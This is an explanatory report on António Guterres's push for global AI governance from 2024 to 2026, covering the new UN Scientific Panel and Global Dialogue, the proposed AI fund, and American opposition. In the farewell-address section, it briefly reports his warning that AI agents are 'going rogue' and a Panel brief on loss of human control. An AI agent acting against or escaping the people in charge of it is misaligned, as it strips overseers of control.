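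There was a practical case for those agreements. A few countries host nearly all the developers of the most advanced models, and they can agree on safety tests faster than 193 governments can, many of which have few AI specialists. Russia's amendment also showed how much unrelated politics can enter a UN negotiation. Small groups can also set rules that spread beyond their members. The Advisory Body's own report describes the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. It isn't based on a treaty, but its members review one another's performance, and countries and companies that ignore its recommendations damage their reputations.

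The Advisory Body replied that AI rules must apply worldwide to work. If only some countries adopt them, others can compete for business by offering weaker protection, and a system built under lax rules in one country can do harm in another. The Body also objected that it would be unfair for a few governments and companies to make decisions that affect people everywhere.

The fairness argument is the stronger of the two. Small forums are worst at deciding who gets access to computing power and training, because the countries that lack them are mostly absent. The effectiveness argument was weaker in 2024 because the most advanced models came from so few countries that an agreement among them could have covered most of the immediate danger. That agreement would have needed China and the United States far more than it needed the other 191 UN members, and the Bletchley summit had included both,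 although the G7 could not. The effectiveness argument gets stronger as the ability to build powerful AI spreads.

The experts described the UN as an "enabling connector" between the G7, the AI summits, the Council of Europe and other bodies, and said that in some areas it should "step aside". Guterres supported their recommendations in full, but he asked the Assembly to make a stark choice, something the experts had not asked of governments.

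## The 2025 speech, the new UN bodies and the farewell address of 2026

In August 2025 the General Assembly kept two of the promises governments had made in the Global Digital Compact by creating the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, so Guterres could for the first time tell leaders about UN institutions devoted to AI. In *Secretary-General's address to the Opening of the General Debate*, delivered on 23 September, he asked governments to make five choices: peace, human rights, climate justice, technology "at the service of humanity", and a stronger UN. He discussed AI as part of the fourth.

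The AI passage runs from "Fourth, we must choose" to "Let us choose wisely". It takes up 352 of about 2,740 words, or 13%, compared with 10% in 2023 and 8% in 2024. Climate change got 386 words, only slightly more than AI, whereas in 2024 it took up more than twice as much of the speech as AI.

Guterres summed up his aim in one line, "The question is not how to stop it, but how to steer it". He did not use the words "existential" or "Great Fracture" in the speech, but he did ask leaders to choose "cooperation over fragmentation", a much milder version of the same worry about a divided world.

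Guterres said that AI was moving faster than regulation, that control of it was concentrated in a few hands, and that its risks were spreading "from biotech to autonomous weapons". He warned of tools for mass surveillance, social control, disruption "and even mass destruction". He also raised AI's energy use and said that the race for critical minerals could stoke conflict. He did not explain the risk from biotechnology, but he came closer the next day at the Security Council. There he warned that AI could make prohibited weapons easier to acquire, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General warns humanity cannot rely on algorithms*. One example would be an AI model that can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. In 2024 he had called AI an existential risk but had not described such a specific route to catastrophe.

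Guterres then laid down three rules: the law must bind every company, the decision to kill must stay with people, and nobody should deploy a system "without transparency, safety, and accountability". Companies already have to obey the law where they operate, so the first rule matters mostly where there is no law on AI. He said these technologies were still "largely ungoverned". The second rule restates his objection to autonomous weapons, but he did not mention the treaty he wanted by 2026. The third is probably the most demanding thing he had asked of AI developers in an annual address. Taken literally, it would keep a model off the market until somebody had shown it was safe, but he did not say who would judge that or how.

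He also said that all countries must be able to design and develop AI, not just consume it. How realistic this is depends on what "develop" means. His Advisory Body had already warned against promising too much computing power. Adapting an existing open model to a local language or a rural clinic costs far less, and many countries could do it with some help.

### What the Assembly created in August 2025

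The Assembly set up both bodies on 26 August 2025, without a vote. The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General holds an open call for candidates and recommends a list, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve.

The Panel's main task is to write an annual report summarizing existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Assembly asked for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can tell governments that a safeguard does not work, but it is not supposed to tell them which law to pass. It also cannot make an AI company hand over its test results.

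The Global Dialogue is a yearly two-day meeting where governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and civil society, and where the Panel presents its report. The Assembly scheduled the first session for Geneva in 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The co-chairs summarise the discussion afterwards. The Advisory Body had wanted two meetings a year.

Neither body can make binding rules, and the Assembly limited both to civilian uses of AI. That limit probably made agreement easier, but it means neither body has a mandate to work on the second of Guterres's three rules.

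Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's president, spoke at a meeting to launch the Dialogue two days after Guterres's address. In *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*, Baerbock (2025) said that changes that once took centuries or decades now happen in months. That pace is hard to reconcile with a forum that meets for only two days a year.

### Paying to close the capacity gap

Guterres told leaders that he had proposed "voluntary financing options" to build computing power, data and skills in developing countries. Governments had asked him for these ideas in the Compact. His main proposal is a Global Fund for AI, which governments, companies and foundations could support. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he set a target of $3 billion for the fund and said this was less than 1% of the annual revenue of a single technology company. That is true only of the very largest companies,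 those with annual revenue of more than $300 billion.

The sum is small enough to be raised plausibly and would buy a good deal of training and shared computing time, but it would not enable many countries to build the most advanced models. A harder problem is that contributions are voluntary. The governments and companies best able to contribute also benefit from their lead in AI, and some of them may see little reason to fund competitors. Others might contribute to win customers or influence, which could leave poorer countries dependent on a donor's technology. Guterres had warned in the 2025 address against countries being "locked into systems" they could not shape or trust.

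In July 2026 the fund was still a proposal. Ajker Patrika, a Bangladeshi newspaper, reported that Guterres said he would urge the General Assembly to create it.

### The American objection

The United States made the main case against these efforts on 24 September 2025, the day after the address, at a Security Council debate on AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said that his government totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He argued that good results would come from free citizens and cooperation between sovereign nations, that bureaucratic management would get in the way, and that too much regulation would hold back innovation. He also saw a danger to progress in a preoccupation with social equity, climate catastrophe and "so-called existential risk", concerns on which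 Guterres had based much of his case for governing AI.

This was a large change from 2024, when the United States, under the previous administration, led the Assembly's first AI resolution. But President Donald Trump had told the Assembly a day earlier that he wanted to use AI to verify compliance with the treaty banning biological weapons, and that he hoped the UN could play a constructive role.

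The objection does not accurately describe the two new bodies, because a panel that writes reports and a meeting that ends in a summary do not control anything. It is more persuasive as a worry about what they might become, because Guterres was asking for "universal guardrails" and told governments to build on the new mechanisms. A forum of 193 countries also includes governments that would use rules on AI and disinformation to silence their critics. However, the United States opposed even the reports. In February 2026, the Assembly appointed the Panel's first 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The opposition matters in practice because American companies hold much of the evidence that the Panel needs.

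Guterres had opened the Security Council debate, before Kratsios spoke. He argued that governments had managed earlier dangerous technologies by setting rules and building institutions, and warned that "the window is closing" to do the same for AI. A year later, he answered the point about sovereignty more directly. In Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he agrees that protecting citizens from AI threats is the first responsibility of any government, but says that global coordination is also indispensable because neither AI nor its risks stop at borders.

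That is a good reply to anyone who thinks national law is enough, because a country that regulates the companies on its territory still can't regulate a foreign model that criminals use against its hospitals. It is a weaker reply to the American position, because Kratsios accepted cooperation between nations but objected to international bodies running it. Guterres would still have to show why the countries with the most advanced AI should cooperate through the UN instead of directly with one another.

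### The first report and the Geneva meeting

The Panel presented a preliminary report on 6 July 2026, less than five months after the Assembly appointed its members, so it was at least faster than the climate panel that Guterres had offered as a model. The Panel warned that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

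Guterres picked out three of the Panel's warnings, according to IANS's *UN Chief* (2026). AI had reached a billion users in two years, far faster than the internet had. A handful of companies and countries held the computing power. Machines could now produce persuasive lies, which made it harder for people to trust what they read and saw. Guterres had been saying much the same since 2023, so these findings probably changed few minds, but they are useful because they give governments that distrust one another's experts a common source to cite. In September, the Panel published a brief on a more contentious subject, AI safety and the loss of human control.

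The first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on the day of the preliminary report and ran until 7 July. Its agenda included AI's risks and opportunities, the divide between rich and poor countries, and human oversight. In his opening remarks, Guterres complained that societies had become the subject of "an experiment" that nobody had planned or agreed to. He named four priorities: safety, human rights, capacity and transparency. L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance, warns against letting technology 'vibe-code' future* (2026) reports that he also warned against letting the technology "vibe-code" the future. The term is programmers' slang for having AI write software from a loose description, often without checking the code. He wanted the big AI companies to disclose their full environmental footprint and to run every data centre on renewable energy by 2030.

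Guterres said his biggest concern was military AI, above all autonomous weapons, even though the Assembly had excluded that subject from the Dialogue's mandate. He could raise it because this was a speech and not a negotiation. Johnson wrote for UN News that killer robots were "already the norm" on the battlefield. Guterres was more cautious in September, when he said they were going from science fiction to military reality.

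### The farewell address

Guterres gave his last annual address on 22 September 2026. He described wars, inequality, climate change and AI as chapters of "the story of power", as quoted in SAnews' *The world must govern power through law, not force* (2026). He presented war and peace, the concentration of wealth, climate chaos and AI as four tests of how people use power.

The biggest change since 2025 was that he spoke openly about losing control of AI. He said that humans were handing over power to machines and that AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, for example by operating a computer, were "going rogue" (English wording from Louis (2026), *UN chief warns of humans handing power to machines*). The Russian translation in ИноСМИ's *Путь к многополярности* (2026) is milder, with agents behaving "more and more unpredictably". The difference is substantial, since a system can be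 unpredictable without working against the people in charge of it.

He also brought back both terms he had dropped. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly begins general debate* (2026) quotes his warning of a Great Fracture into two blocs with separate economic, technological and security systems. He urged AI rivals to work together as the Cold War powers had done "to manage shared existential risks", according to ABC News' *UN chief says power has polarized the world* (2026).

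His requests were also more specific than in 2025, when he had asked for guardrails without saying much about who should build them. *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate* (Moyo, 2026) reports that he asked the leading AI countries to share information about emerging safety risks, cooperate on testing and work towards common safeguards. He wanted the next phase to focus on pacing AI development responsibly, and called for a multilateral framework for managing risk, with independent oversight.

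The most likely reason for the change is that people who build AI had become more alarmed. At a press conference on 16 September, Guterres said that a growing number of them were warning that AI was developing faster than their understanding of its risks, and that some wanted a pause. He took the idea seriously but said that slowing down when the risks become too great would take "more than good intentions". He thought that voluntary pauses would fail if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied". A company that stops alone loses ground to its competitors, and without verification it cannot know whether the others have stopped.

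Pacing therefore needs some form of inspection, a part of the nuclear watchdog's work that Guterres had stopped mentioning by September 2023. In 2026 he again asked for independent oversight, but he did not say who would carry it out or how much risk should trigger a slowdown.

Trump, by contrast, told the Assembly, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," using his preferred name for AI, though he also promised to monitor its risks. A government that sees AI this way will not slow down unless it is confident that its rivals are slowing down too, which makes verification both more important and harder to negotiate.

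### A deadline for his successor

In Barbados on 23 November, Guterres called for a framework within a year. The next day he told the Security Council that governments should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems, common methods for evaluating and verifying risks, and the safeguards those risks require (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He added that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account. The aviation example answers the American argument about innovation, since the airline industry grew despite strict safety rules.

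In the same speech he asked states to "urgently launch" negotiations on autonomous weapons. He had originally wanted them to finish by 2026.

His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will be in office for most of the year he allowed for the framework. The Security Council recommends a candidate and the Assembly makes the appointment. By 18 September the Council had held three straw polls, which are informal secret votes, but no clear favourite had emerged. Michelle Bachelet, a former president of Chile, then withdrew, leaving seven candidates, four of them women, as 萧 and 于 (2026) reported in *古特雷斯发出警告，联合国大会讨论“重建信任”*. The United States can veto any candidate in the Council.
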